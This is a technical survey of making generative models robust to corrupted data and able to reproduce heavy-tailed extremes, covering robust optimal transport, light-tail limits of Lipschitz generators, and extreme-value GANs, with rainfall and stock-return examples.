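A GAN for images or rainfall has to learn the whole distribution. The ordinary Wasserstein distance makes this difficult when some of the data is corrupted, because the generator can reach a distance of zero only by matching every training point, including the corrupted ones.

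Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, relaxed this requirement by giving each real sample x a weight w(x), which a small network learns:

min over G and w, max over D: E[w(x)·D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The discriminator D has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and scores real samples high. The weights are nonnegative, average 1, and satisfy E[(w(x) − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ. Since the weights minimize the objective, they shrink on the real samples with the highest scores, which the generator has most trouble matching. The theory of unbalanced optimal transport already allowed such relaxation, but its usual formula needs two linked discriminators, and Balaji and colleagues could not get it to train stably.

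The constant ρ limits how much data the weights can remove. To remove a fraction γ, the weights must be 0 on that fraction and 1/(1 − γ) on the rest, which requires ρ = γ/(2(1 − γ)). For γ = 1%, ρ is about 0.005. If the outliers are at least as far from the clean data as the generated samples are, this choice guarantees that the robust distance never exceeds the clean one. But the theorem gives no lower bound on the robust distance, which can be zero for a generator that omits 1% of the clean data.

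Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, found a simpler method. They define a distance that deletes up to a fraction ε of the real data before measuring transport. A duality result turns the deletion into a small change to the Wasserstein GAN objective:

mean of D(x) − (1 − ε) · mean of D(G(z)) − ε · max of D(x)

The maximum is over the real samples in the batch, and the change takes one line of code. Suppose a record has 99 days with 10 mm and one with 212 mm, while the generator always produces 10 mm. With D(x) = x, the ordinary objective is 12.02 − 10 = 2.02. With ε = 0.01, the new objective is 12.02 − 9.9 − 2.12 = 0, so it no longer penalizes the generator for missing the 212 mm day. In general, the best discriminator is flat over the deleted points, so no gradient there pulls generated samples toward them.

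This method is closely related to loss trimming, which drops the training samples with the largest losses. Nietert and colleagues proved that, for finite datasets, their distance between two sets of points drops the fraction ε of each set with the highest discriminator values. (For the second set, the relevant values are those of a transformed discriminator.)

#### Contaminated images

Balaji and colleagues mixed handwritten digits in with the CIFAR-10 photographs. FID against the clean photographs fell from 37.5 at ρ = 0 to 29.9 at ρ = 0.1. They also trained on a collection of sketches that contained stray photographs and other images. An ordinary GAN reproduced some of the stray images, whereas the robust one gave them low weights and produced only sketches.

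Nietert and colleagues replaced a fifth of a face dataset with handwritten digits. A StyleGAN2 with the modified objective produced almost only faces. They then compared methods on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images replaced by noise:

| Method | FID early in training | FID at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.19 | 31.40 |
| Balaji and colleagues' weights | 60.92 | 30.44 |
| Nietert and colleagues' penalty | 38.61 | 18.87 |

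The penalty improved results much more than the weights did, but Nietert and colleagues used the weighted method's default settings, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

These tests use contamination that a person can recognize at a glance, and they hardly examine what happens to rare but genuine images. In the face experiment, ε was 0.25 although only 20% of the data were digits, so the objective could discard another 5% of the dataset, or one face in sixteen, without penalty. When Balaji and colleagues trained on clean data, FID changed by at most one point, and they concluded that their method had dropped no part of the distribution. But FID barely changes when a few rare images are lost, and the ten CIFAR-10 categories are equally common, so none is rare. Their setting of ρ = 0.3 would have allowed the weights to delete 37.5% of the data.

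*Experts-Guided Unbalanced Optimal Transport for ISP Learning from Unpaired and/or Paired Data* (2025) applies unbalanced optimal transport to image processing in cameras, because ordinary optimal transport lets a few outliers distort the result. *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (2026) extends the method to generators that take a condition, such as a class label, as input.

### When the discriminator's feedback is wrong

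In *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018) corrupted the discriminator's feedback to the generator but left the training data intact. In their simplest model, the discriminator trains normally and computes a probability D, but with probability p the generator receives 1 − D instead. Such errors might come from a faulty channel or from deliberate masking to protect private data.

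With the best possible discriminator, the original GAN's objective for the generator becomes

2·JS − log 4 − p·[ KL(p_data ‖ p_g) + KL(p_g ‖ p_data) ]

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. JS has an upper limit but KL does not. For any p above zero, the generator can therefore push the objective to minus infinity by producing samples that look nothing like the data. At p = 0.4 this happens easily. If D is 0.9 on real samples and 0.1 on generated ones, the objective is −1.97, which is better for the generator than the −1.39 it would get by matching the data exactly. Rare errors are much less dangerous in practice. At p = 0.01, bad samples beat perfect ones only when the discriminator's score for them is below about 10⁻³⁰.

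Xu and colleagues replaced the logarithm with an increasing function f that is antisymmetric around ½, so that f(1 − D) = −f(D). One example is f(D) = D − ½. The average feedback is then

(1 − p)·f(D) + p·f(1 − D) = (1 − 2p)·f(D)

At p = 0.4 the signal has a fifth of its normal strength but still points the right way. It disappears at p = 0.5 and reverses above that.

Their main theorem covers any alteration of the score, not only flips. The best generator reproduces the data distribution if both networks use such functions, the discriminator is optimal, and the generator receives the true score more than half the time. If the discriminator keeps the logarithm and only the generator changes, the result still holds when the alterations meet some conditions, such as leaving a score of ½ unchanged.

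In a test with eight clusters of points and p = 0.4, one of the new losses recovered all eight, but the original GAN did not. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues replaced the discriminator's output D with 1 − D, √D or D², each with probability 0.1. The original GAN seemed to collapse to a single output, while the new losses still worked. Clipping the discriminator's weights made the original GAN more resistant to corruption, but only within a narrow range of settings. Without corruption, three related losses with a gradient penalty had Inception Scores between 7.76 and 7.93 on CIFAR-10, about the same as WGAN-GP's 7.86.

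The theorem assumes that errors occur at random, regardless of which sample the discriminator is scoring. A faulty channel might produce errors like this, but an attacker could corrupt the feedback on every storm and leave the rest intact. If storms make up 1% of the samples, 99% of the feedback would be correct, but the generator would still learn nothing reliable about storms.

### A broken gauge or a record storm?

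Trimming can do similar damage even without an attacker. A 50-year daily record has about 18,260 rows, so discarding the most distant 1% removes about 183. Those could include the wettest day of every year, along with any faulty readings.

The robust objective allows the generator to leave these days out but does not force it to. In the 100-day example, the distance is zero both for a generator that always produces 10 mm and for one that produces 212 mm on 1% of days, so the objective does not favor the second.

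Neither a better algorithm nor more readings from the same gauge could solve this problem. Suppose 99% of readings are 10 mm and 1% are 212 mm. The high readings may all be storms, or they may all be faults on days when 10 mm fell. The true rainfall distributions in these two cases are 2.02 mm apart in Wasserstein distance, so any generator trained on this record is at least 1.01 mm from one of them. Nietert and colleagues used a similar pair of distributions to prove a lower limit on the error of every robust estimate of Wasserstein distance.

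*Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses transport cost for the opposite purpose, to generate outliers. It scores candidate points by their transport cost from the ordinary data. It also requires the candidates to be semantically feasible, because distance from the data alone doesn't make an outlier useful.

Some kinds of extra information help only a little:

- **The contamination rate.** Knowing that 1% of rows are faulty tells the user how many to remove, but not which ones.
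- **A limit on the clean data's spread.** If the mean square of true daily rainfall is at most 400 mm², at most 1% of true days can exceed 200 mm. A record with 3% of days above 200 mm must then contain faults on at least 2% of days, but any particular reading could still be real.
- **A wide gap.** Nietert and colleagues proved that their distance recovers the clean value exactly when the outliers are further from the clean data than any two clean points are from each other. If true rainfall ranges from 0 to 212 mm, a fault would have to read above 424 mm. A gauge jammed at 212 does not qualify.

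A second gauge is much more informative, but only if the method uses it well. In the two-gauge record, the readings in mm were (212, 195) for the storm and (212, 0) for the fault. The storm is 288 mm from a dry day at (0, 0) and the fault is only 212 mm away, so a method that trims by distance would discard the storm first. The difference between the gauges is 17 mm for the storm and 212 mm for the fault, which separates the two correctly. This check can also go wrong, since a small thunderstorm may soak one gauge and miss the other. Radar images or a maintenance log could settle such cases.

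Training can use this kind of evidence through the sample weights. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* describes a 2024 method that uses prior knowledge to reduce the influence of suspect data. Balaji and colleagues' objective could do the same if the user set w(x) to zero for rows that fail an independent check and weighted all other rows equally, however extreme.

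## Why do ordinary GANs miss rare extremes?

Trimming outliers can remove a record storm from the training objective, but GANs that don't trim outliers also produce too few extremes. One reason is that a network that stretches distances by a limited factor cannot turn Gaussian noise into a heavy-tailed distribution. Another is that training gives the generator very little information about rare events.

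### Light tails, heavy tails and the tail index

A variable has a light tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Gaussian, exponential and bounded variables all have light tails.

Many heavy tails follow a power law,

P(|X| > x) ≈ c · x^(−α)

where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. For illustration, suppose that storm totals in centimetres follow a Pareto distribution with index 2, so that P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. One storm in 100 then exceeds 10 cm, and one in 400 exceeds 20 cm. An exponential tail with the same probability at 10 cm would put only one storm in 10,000 above 20 cm, and a Gaussian centred on zero only about one in 600,000.

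The index also determines which averages exist, because the average of |X|^k is finite only if k is less than α. The Pareto storms have a mean of 2 cm but infinite variance. The Cauchy distribution has no mean because its index is 1.

Extreme value theory often uses the reciprocal, ξ = 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) follow this convention and call a tail heavy only if ξ is above zero. Their definition excludes the lognormal distribution, whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law.

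### The limit on a Lipschitz generator

Let G(z) be one output of a generator, such as the storm total at gauge A, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of G. L is finite for most networks because each layer and each common activation function stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and L is at most the product of these factors.

The output can therefore be far from G(0) only if the noise vector is long:

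|G(z)| ≤ |G(0)| + L · ‖z‖

Gaussian noise vectors with large norms are extremely rare. *Copula & Marginal Flows* (Wiese, Knobloch and Korn, 2019) proves that a Lipschitz generator cannot make tails heavier than those of its noise, apart from a change of scale. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves a similar result for every kind of light-tailed noise.

This argument gives poor numbers when the noise has many entries. With 100 entries, ‖z‖ is usually about 10, so with L = 2 the inequality allows even a typical output to be 20 cm from G(0). A sharper proof starts from the median output m. Half of the noise probability lies in the set where G(z) ≤ m. If a noise vector produces more than m + t, it must be more than t/L away from every point in that set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much probability can lie that far away, which gives

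P(G(z) > m + t) ≤ P(N > t/L)

where N is a single standard Gaussian number. The length of the noise vector no longer matters. A standard version of this result uses the mean μ and covers both tails:

P(|G(z) − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (2L²))

For L = 2 and t = 10, the right side is 2 · exp(−12.5), or about 0.0000075. The Pareto variable exceeds 10 with probability 0.01. The next table measures both distributions from their own means:

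| Distance from the mean | Generator with L = 2, at most | Pareto with index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.088 | 0.020 |
| 10 cm | 0.0000075 | 0.0069 |
| 20 cm | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.0021 |

The limit does not prevent the generator from producing 5 cm storms as often as it should. But the generator produces 10 cm storms at most about a thousandth as often as it should, and 20 cm storms almost never.

### Tam and Dunson's general result

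Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extended this bound to generators with many outputs. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, p outputs and any direction u of length 1, they proved that

P(|u · (G(z) − E[G(z)])| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (C²·p·L²·‖Σ‖))

where C is a fixed constant and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the noise in any direction. The theorem assumes that the trained network has finite depth, width and weights, and that its activation functions are Lipschitz. These conditions cover most feed-forward networks. More training data or a larger network cannot remove the limit, although either may change L.

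Changing the noise helps only if the new noise has heavy tails. Tam and Dunson proved that noise from a log-concave distribution, such as the uniform or exponential, gives output tails that fall at least exponentially fast. With uniform noise, a Lipschitz generator's output cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Huster and colleagues trained such a GAN on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, and every sample it generated was between −15 and 15.

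Exponentiating a generator's output breaks the Lipschitz assumption. With Gaussian input noise, the output then has roughly lognormal tails. Huster and colleagues found this to be a significant improvement, but the tails were still too light for power-law data.

#### Diffusion models

A diffusion model adds fresh noise in most of its steps, so its output depends on that noise as well as the starting noise. Tam and Dunson joined all of this noise into one long Gaussian vector. Each step is a Lipschitz function of that vector, and so is the whole chain, with a constant of at most the product of the steps' constants. Because the Gaussian inequality does not depend on the vector's dimension, the output again has light tails.

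That product can be very large. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by up to 1%, the product is about 21,000, and the bound gives little information until t is in the tens of thousands. The theorem therefore describes the shape of a diffusion model's tail very far out, but it may not restrict any value a user would care about.

#### Networks without a Lipschitz limit

Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, dropped the assumption of a finite L. They used the Gaussian Poincaré inequality,

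Var(G(z)) ≤ E[ ‖∇G(z)‖² ]

which requires a generator with a large output variance to have large gradients on average. A Student-t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom has a tail index of 2.1 and a variance of 21, so the root-mean-square gradient must be at least 4.6. For the Pareto storms it must be infinite. A steep generator also magnifies small errors in its input, such as rounding errors. Designers who limit the slope to keep a model numerically stable also limit its tails.

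### What the theorem leaves open

A Lipschitz generator can still fit a heavy-tailed distribution well over any bounded range. To reproduce the Pareto storms from one Gaussian number z, match the quantiles:

T(z) = 1 / √P(N > z)

The slope of this curve is the Gaussian density at z divided by the storm density at T(z). It is 13 where the output is 10 cm, 31 at 20 cm and 198 at 100 cm, and it keeps rising without limit.

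A generator that follows the curve up to 20 cm and then continues in a straight line has a Lipschitz constant of 31 and matches the Pareto distribution exactly for 399 storms in 400. But it gives a storm above 100 cm a probability of about 0.00000004, when the correct value is 0.0001. Many networks also eventually become linear. A network with ReLU activations has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear along any line through the noise space.

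The light-tail theorem does not contradict earlier, more optimistic results, because a generator can be close to its target in Wasserstein distance and still miss the tail. For example, if a generator replaces every storm above 100 cm with one of exactly 100 cm, its distance from the Pareto distribution is only 0.01 cm. The earlier results concern this distance. *A Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Neural Networks for Expressing Probability Distributions* (Lu and Lu, 2020) proves under some assumptions that networks can bring a simple noise distribution arbitrarily close to a target, and *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions* (2021) relates the remaining error to the number of parameters.

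Total variation hides it too, since the same replacement adds only 0.0001 to the distance. In *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, Yu and Yu (2026) proved that an ordinary Gaussian diffusion model can approach a heavy-tailed target in total variation as the training data grow. For power-law tails, the guaranteed rate depends on the tail index. This guarantee also allows the generated distribution to have the wrong shape far from the centre.

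### Why training makes the problem worse

Tam and Dunson trained GANs on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated samples matched the centre of the distribution well but contained no outliers. Using six or eight layers instead of four did not help, nor did changing the number of noise entries. A diffusion model failed in the same way. They also trained a GAN on 4,096 daily returns of the S&P 500 and Dow Jones stock indices. It reproduced the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones.

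The theorem alone does not explain these failures, because the missing values were within the range of the training data. About one Cauchy draw in 10,000 exceeds 3,183 in a given coordinate. To match the distribution at that point, the generator needs a slope of about 12,600, which a four-layer network could reach if each layer stretched distances about elevenfold. Such a network satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but training did not produce one.

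#### Too few examples

A storm that occurs once in 10,000 draws appears in only about one training batch in 40 if each batch contains 256 rows. The GAN has no examples of storms larger than the largest in the record. Wiese and colleagues conclude that the tail "cannot be learned and has to be extrapolated".

Diffusion models face the same shortage of extreme examples. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) derives an error bound for Gaussian diffusion that shrinks more slowly as data is added when the target has a heavier tail.

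#### Losses that barely register the tail

Suppose a generator reproduces everything except the most extreme 1 in 10,000 storms. With the best discriminator, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises by about 0.000035, compared with a maximum of 0.69. The rise is the same whether the missing storms brought 100 cm or 1,000 cm.

Likelihood is also not very sensitive to rare extremes. RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, describes tests of normalizing flows, which are invertible generators that can compute each sample's probability density. Giving these models heavier-tailed noise let them learn the tails but barely changed their likelihood on test data, because most test samples come from the centre of the distribution.

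Some losses also give distant points a very weak gradient. Huster and colleagues consider a bounded distance, r/(1 + r), where r is the ordinary distance between two samples. Its slope is 0.25 at r = 1 but only about 0.0001 at r = 100. A generated storm that is 100 cm too small therefore receives almost no correction.

#### Distances that become infinite

The Wasserstein distance grows with the size of a missing extreme, so it avoids this weakness. But Huster and colleagues point out that it may be infinite unless both distributions have finite means. A Lipschitz generator with Gaussian noise always has a finite mean. If the tail index of the data is 1 or less, the data have an infinite mean and their distance from every such generator is infinite, so the exact distance cannot be used to rank generators.

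Huster and colleagues also examined the energy distance,

2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are independent real samples, and Y and Y′ are independent generated ones. With real data of this kind, the first two averages are both infinite, so the formula has no defined value.

Training uses finite batches, so the estimates stay finite but become erratic. With a Pareto index of 1, about one in 40 batches of 256 samples contains a value above 10,000, which alone adds at least 39 to the batch average. The gradients can jump too, and averaging over more batches does not stabilize them.

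One experiment separates this problem from the generator's light tails. Huster and colleagues built a dataset with 1,000 variables and drew the value of ξ for each one evenly between 0.5 and 3, so about four-fifths of the variables had infinite means. They measured tail error as the area between the real and generated tail curves on logarithmic axes:

| Generator noise | Training loss | Tail error |
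|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Energy distance | 132 |
| Heavy-tailed | Energy distance | 197 |
| Heavy-tailed | Energy distance with compressed distances | 28 |

Heavy-tailed noise made the result worse unless the loss was changed too. With the ordinary energy distance as the loss, the GAN often learned a tail on only one side of a variable. The third row shows the complete Pareto GAN, which combines heavy-tailed noise with a loss that stays finite.

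### Could robust training thin the tails further?

Penalizing a generator's sensitivity to its latent noise should lower its effective Lipschitz constant, L, which could make its tails even thinner. This is an inference from the theorems, and none of these papers tests it. Lowering L from 2 to 1 reduces the bound at 10 cm from 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻²². A smaller average squared gradient also lowers the Poincaré inequality's upper bound on the output's variance.

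Such a penalty would also be strongest at the extremes. The slope of the Pareto curve is 0.56 at the median storm and 31 at a 20 cm storm, so a penalty on the squared slope is about 3,000 times as large at the 20 cm storm as at the median.

The size of the effect would depend on the method. RGAN, which trains its generator on worst-case latent noise, does not penalize the slope directly, and it perturbs the noise by a length of only 0.01. At a slope of 31, that perturbation changes a 20 cm storm by about 0.3 cm, which might not be enough to affect training. Larger perturbations or an explicit slope penalty would be riskier. The usual gradient penalties on a discriminator do not limit the generator's slope, so this argument does not apply to them.

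## How can a generator be given heavy tails?

A training set has no examples beyond its most extreme observation, so a generator needs some assumption about how the tail continues. Extreme value theory offers a standard one, the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Most heavy-tailed GANs build this assumption, or a similar one, into the generator and learn the rest in training. They differ in how much they fix in advance and in how well they handle extremes that occur in several variables at once.

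### The generalized Pareto distribution

The GPD describes how far values exceed a high threshold u:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at u + σ/|ξ|.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies this choice. For a broad class of distributions, including the Gaussian, Student-t and Cauchy, the distribution of the excess approaches a GPD as the threshold rises. The theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold must be, and the user still has to estimate ξ and σ.

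Suppose that rainfall exceeds 50 mm on 5% of wet days and that σ is 10. The level that rainfall exceeds with probability p is then

x = 50 + (10/ξ) · ((0.05/p)^ξ − 1)

| Shape ξ | Level for p = 0.001 | Level for p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 77 mm | 91 mm |
| 0 | 89 mm | 135 mm |
| 0.2 | 109 mm | 275 mm |
| 0.4 | 145 mm | 779 mm |

The answer depends heavily on the GPD's shape parameter, which is hard to estimate. A record of 2,000 wet days contains about 100 values above the threshold. If the true shape is 0.2, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate from 100 values has a standard error of about 0.12, so an estimate of 0.4 would not be very surprising. A higher threshold makes the GPD more accurate but leaves fewer values to fit.

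### Pareto GAN: heavy-tailed noise

Huster and colleagues replaced the generator's Gaussian noise with GPD noise, which is easy to produce from a uniform random number U between 0 and 1:

Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ

At ξ = 0.4, a draw of U = 0.01 gives a noise value of 13.3, and a draw of 0.0001 gives 97. The light-tail theorem does not apply to such noise. Far from the centre, a ReLU network only scales and shifts the noise. Huster and colleagues proved that if the output has no upper limit, the distribution of its excess over a threshold converges, as the threshold rises, to a GPD with the same ξ as the noise.

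The user therefore has to estimate ξ from the training data before training. The network learns the scale of the tail and the rest of the distribution, but it cannot correct a wrong ξ. When several variables have different tails, the method feeds the network noise with ξ = 1 and raises the absolute value of each output to its own power β, keeping the sign. This gives that output a tail with ξ = β.

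Pareto GAN keeps the energy distance finite by replacing the distance r between two samples with r^(1/γ), which has a finite mean whenever γ is larger than ξ. For example, storm sizes that follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = 1 have an infinite mean, but the mean of their square roots (γ = 2) is 2. The new distance also keeps a usable gradient for extremes. At r = 100, the slope of the square root is 0.05, about 500 times that of the bounded distance r/(1 + r).

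For single variables, Huster and colleagues used four datasets: times between keystrokes, daily views of Wikipedia articles, numbers of connections in the LiveJournal social network, and daily price changes of S&P 500 stocks. They trained and tuned on small fractions of each dataset and tested on the rest, so the test data contained more extreme events than the training data. The next table gives the area between the real and generated tail curves on logarithmic axes:

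| Generator | Keystrokes | Wikipedia | LiveJournal | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.8 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian noise, exponentiated output | 41.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Pareto GAN | 21.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Pareto GAN had the most accurate tail on every dataset, but its fit to the bulk of the data was less consistent. On the S&P 500 data, the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions was 0.062, compared with 0.011 for uniform noise.

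The theorem covers each variable separately but not joint extremes, which the network has to learn. Experiments give some evidence that it can. In the 1,000-variable test described earlier, the data lay on a 100-dimensional surface. Pareto GAN generated points closer to that surface than a GAN with Gaussian noise did, with a mean log distance of 7.7 compared with 22.1.

Girard, Gobet and Pachebat (2024), in *Deep generative modeling of multivariate dependent extremes*, studied joint extremes directly. Their HTGAN also uses heavy-tailed noise, and it reproduced the dependence between extremes better than a GAN with light-tailed noise. The match improved as they added entries to the noise vector, probably because the largest outputs of such a generator nearly always come from a single huge entry. Each entry moves the output in one fixed direction, so with two positive entries, the largest storms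 would cluster around two fixed ratios of rainfall at gauge A to rainfall at gauge B, and adding entries allows more ratios.

### EV-GAN: a transformed output

*EV-GAN* (Allouche, Girard and Gobet, 2022) keeps the noise bounded and changes the generator's output instead. For a single variable and noise u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect generator is the quantile function q(u), which gives the value that a fraction u of the data falls below. If the variable is heavy-tailed, q(u) goes to infinity as u approaches 1, which a ReLU network with bounded noise cannot reproduce.

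EV-GAN's network instead learns the function

f(u) = −log q(u) / log((1 − u²)/2)

and a fixed formula converts the result back:

q(u) = ((1 − u²)/2)^(−f(u))

For the Pareto storms with index 2, whose shape ξ is 0.5, the two functions behave very differently:

| u | q(u) | f(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 cm | 0.353 |
| 0.99 | 10 cm | 0.499 |
| 0.9999 | 100 cm | 0.500 |

The storm grows tenfold between the last two rows, while f barely changes. For any power-law tail, f approaches ξ as u approaches 1. The network therefore learns the shape during training, so the user does not have to estimate it first. The method still assumes a power-law tail.

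#### The error rate

For some distributions, f becomes very steep near u = 1. EV-GAN adds six fixed functions with trainable weights to fit the steepest parts, and the network learns the smoother remainder. How well the network can learn it depends on a negative number ρ. The more negative ρ is, the faster the data approach a pure power law.

In a short companion paper, *On the approximation of extreme quantiles with neural networks*, Allouche, Girard and Gobet proved that a network with J neurons can reduce the largest error in f at the rate 1/J² if ρ is at most −2, and at the rate J^ρ if ρ is between −2 and −1. Doubling the neurons thus divides the error bound by 4 when ρ is at most −2, and by 2.8 when ρ = −1.5.

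The theorem does not cover values of ρ between −1 and 0, which are common. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ρ = −2/ν, so the theorem excludes every Student-t distribution with a finite variance, including those that analysts often fit to stock returns. The theorem also bounds the error in f rather than in the size of the storm. If f is too high by 0.05, the 1-in-10,000 storm is 58% too large and the 1-in-a-million storm is about twice too large. Like other approximation theorems, it proves that a good network exists but not that GAN training will find it.

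#### Stock indices

In a 2026 lecture, *Simulation of extreme values with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Allouche, Girard and Gobet compared EV-GAN with the best ordinary GAN they could train on daily stock-index returns. The tail error is the mean squared error in the logarithms of the largest 1% of values, and the dependence error measures how badly the generated indices move together:

| Data | Days | Tail error, GAN | Tail error, EV-GAN | Dependence error, GAN | Dependence error, EV-GAN |
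|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 3,173 | 0.029 | 0.004 | — | — |
| Two European indices | 2,504 | 0.058 | 0.007 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Three Asian indices | 1,378 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Six world indices | 548 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 24.8 | 3.5 |

For the Dutch AEX index, the slope of the tail on logarithmic axes, which estimates ξ, was 0.256 in the data, 0.263 for EV-GAN and 0.086 for the ordinary GAN. The last row of the table is weak evidence about extremes because it uses only about six values per index (1% of 548 days).

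Despite its lower dependence errors, EV-GAN does not capture joint extremes. Its formula makes each output very large only when that output's own noise entry is close to 1, and these entries are independent. The network can still link the outputs for gauges A and B at moderate levels, but sufficiently extreme storms at the two gauges will almost never coincide. This follows from the formula for any finite network, so more training would not fix it. Allouche and colleagues list joint extremes as future work.

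*ExceedGAN* (2026), a successor by the same researchers, generates only values above a high threshold. It models how fast the logarithm of the quantile grows beyond that threshold, with extra terms that correct for departures from a pure power law. Allouche and colleagues report that it beat both EV-GAN and an ordinary GAN in 44 of 54 simulated settings with two variables. Its error bound, too, applies only to single variables.

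### evtGAN: classical tails, learned dependence

Boulaguiem, Zscheischler and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory*, divided the problem differently. Their evtGAN uses a classical statistical model for the tail at each location and a GAN only for the dependence between locations. It works with yearly maxima instead of values above a threshold. The standard model for maxima is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution,

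P(M ≤ z) = exp( −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) )

where μ sets the location and ξ has the same meaning as in the GPD. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a GEV distribution to the yearly maxima at each location.
2. Replace each maximum with its rank among the years, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Train a convolutional GAN on the resulting maps of ranks.
4. Generate new maps of ranks.
5. Convert each rank back to a temperature or rainfall total with the fitted GEV distribution.

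The GAN never has to produce a heavy tail, because ranks are bounded. If it generates a rank of 0.999 at some location, step 5 converts this to the once-in-a-thousand-years level under the GEV model. The GEV model also handles light and bounded tails, which climate data can have. Most of the fitted shape parameters for temperature were below zero, which indicates a bounded tail, while those for rainfall ranged from −0.15 to 0.25.

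Boulaguiem and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated years from a climate model, which avoids the short records and warming trends of real observations. The data included the hottest summer day and the wettest winter day of each year on an 18 × 22 grid over western Europe. They trained on 50 years and kept the rest for testing.

Boulaguiem and colleagues compared evtGAN, mostly through plots, with the same kind of GAN without GEV tails and with the Brown–Resnick model, a standard statistical model of spatial extremes. The plain GAN never produced a value outside the range of its 50 training years, whereas evtGAN went beyond that range in a way that resembled the test data. They measured dependence between locations by the extremal correlation, which is the probability that one location is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever rarer events. In plots for 100 random locations,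 evtGAN's values scattered around the correct ones. The Brown–Resnick model overestimated weak dependence, partly because in that model dependence varies only with distance and never vanishes. evtGAN's errors shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 100 years, and they were larger for rainfall than for temperature.

evtGAN is designed to generate joint extremes. The yearly maxima at two gauges may fall on different days, however, so a generated map shows a bad winter across Europe rather than a single storm. Theory supports the tail at each location, but the dependence between locations comes entirely from the GAN. With 50 training years, each location has only one value in its top 2%, and nothing in the method governs how the GAN extends the dependence to thousand-year events. Boulaguiem and colleagues deliberately left out the classical theory of joint maxima because it needs much stronger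 assumptions than the theory for single variables, may not suit locations whose extremes become independent, and is hard to impose on a neural network.

### Separating size from direction

Some newer methods build a theory of joint extremes into the generator. They describe each extreme event by its overall size and its direction, meaning how that size is divided among the variables. Under an assumption called multivariate regular variation, size and direction become independent as events grow larger. The methods can then use the directions of the many moderately extreme events to model the directions of events too rare to appear in the data.

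*Wasserstein-Aitchison GAN for angular measures of multivariate extremes* (Lhaut, Rootzén and Segers, 2025) first puts all the variables on a common scale of rarity. For example, a day with 1-in-1,000-day rainfall at gauge A and 1-in-500-day rainfall at gauge B becomes (1000, 500). Its size is the sum, 1,500, and its direction is (2/3, 1/3). The WA-GAN learns the directions of the largest events with a Wasserstein GAN, draws their sizes from a Pareto distribution, and converts each variable back to millimetres with its own GPD, so each variable can have its own ξ.

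WA-GAN performed well against HTGAN and another GAN based on the GPD, on simulated data with up to 50 variables and on the returns of 30 industry portfolios. But it assumes every extreme event affects all the variables, so it cannot handle events such as a small thunderstorm that soaks one gauge and misses the other.

#### The stress-law method

Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, apply the same idea to the original data without rescaling, and prove approximation guarantees. Let R be the length of a data vector and t a high threshold. For heavy-tailed data with index α, they show that the density of events with R > t is approximately

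α · t^α · r^(−(α+1)) · h(direction)

where h is the density of directions among events beyond t. Their method, SS-GEN, has a short recipe. Keep the data points beyond t, train an ordinary GAN on their directions, and estimate α from their lengths. To generate an event, draw a direction from the GAN and multiply it by a length t·U^(−1/α), where U is again uniform. At α = 2.5, a draw of U = 0.01 gives a length of 6.3t. Ordinary noise is enough for the GAN because directions are bounded.

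Gupta and Deo proved that, as t grows, the ratio of the true density to SS-GEN's density approaches 1 everywhere in the tail. The same is true of the ratio of true to estimated probabilities for rare sets of events, such as all losses above a high level. They also have a version for lighter tails, including Gaussian ones, in which the typical size depends on the direction. Its guarantee is much weaker, because only the ratio of the logarithms approaches 1. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is 10⁻⁷·⁶, the logarithms differ by 5%, but the estimate is 2.5 times too high.

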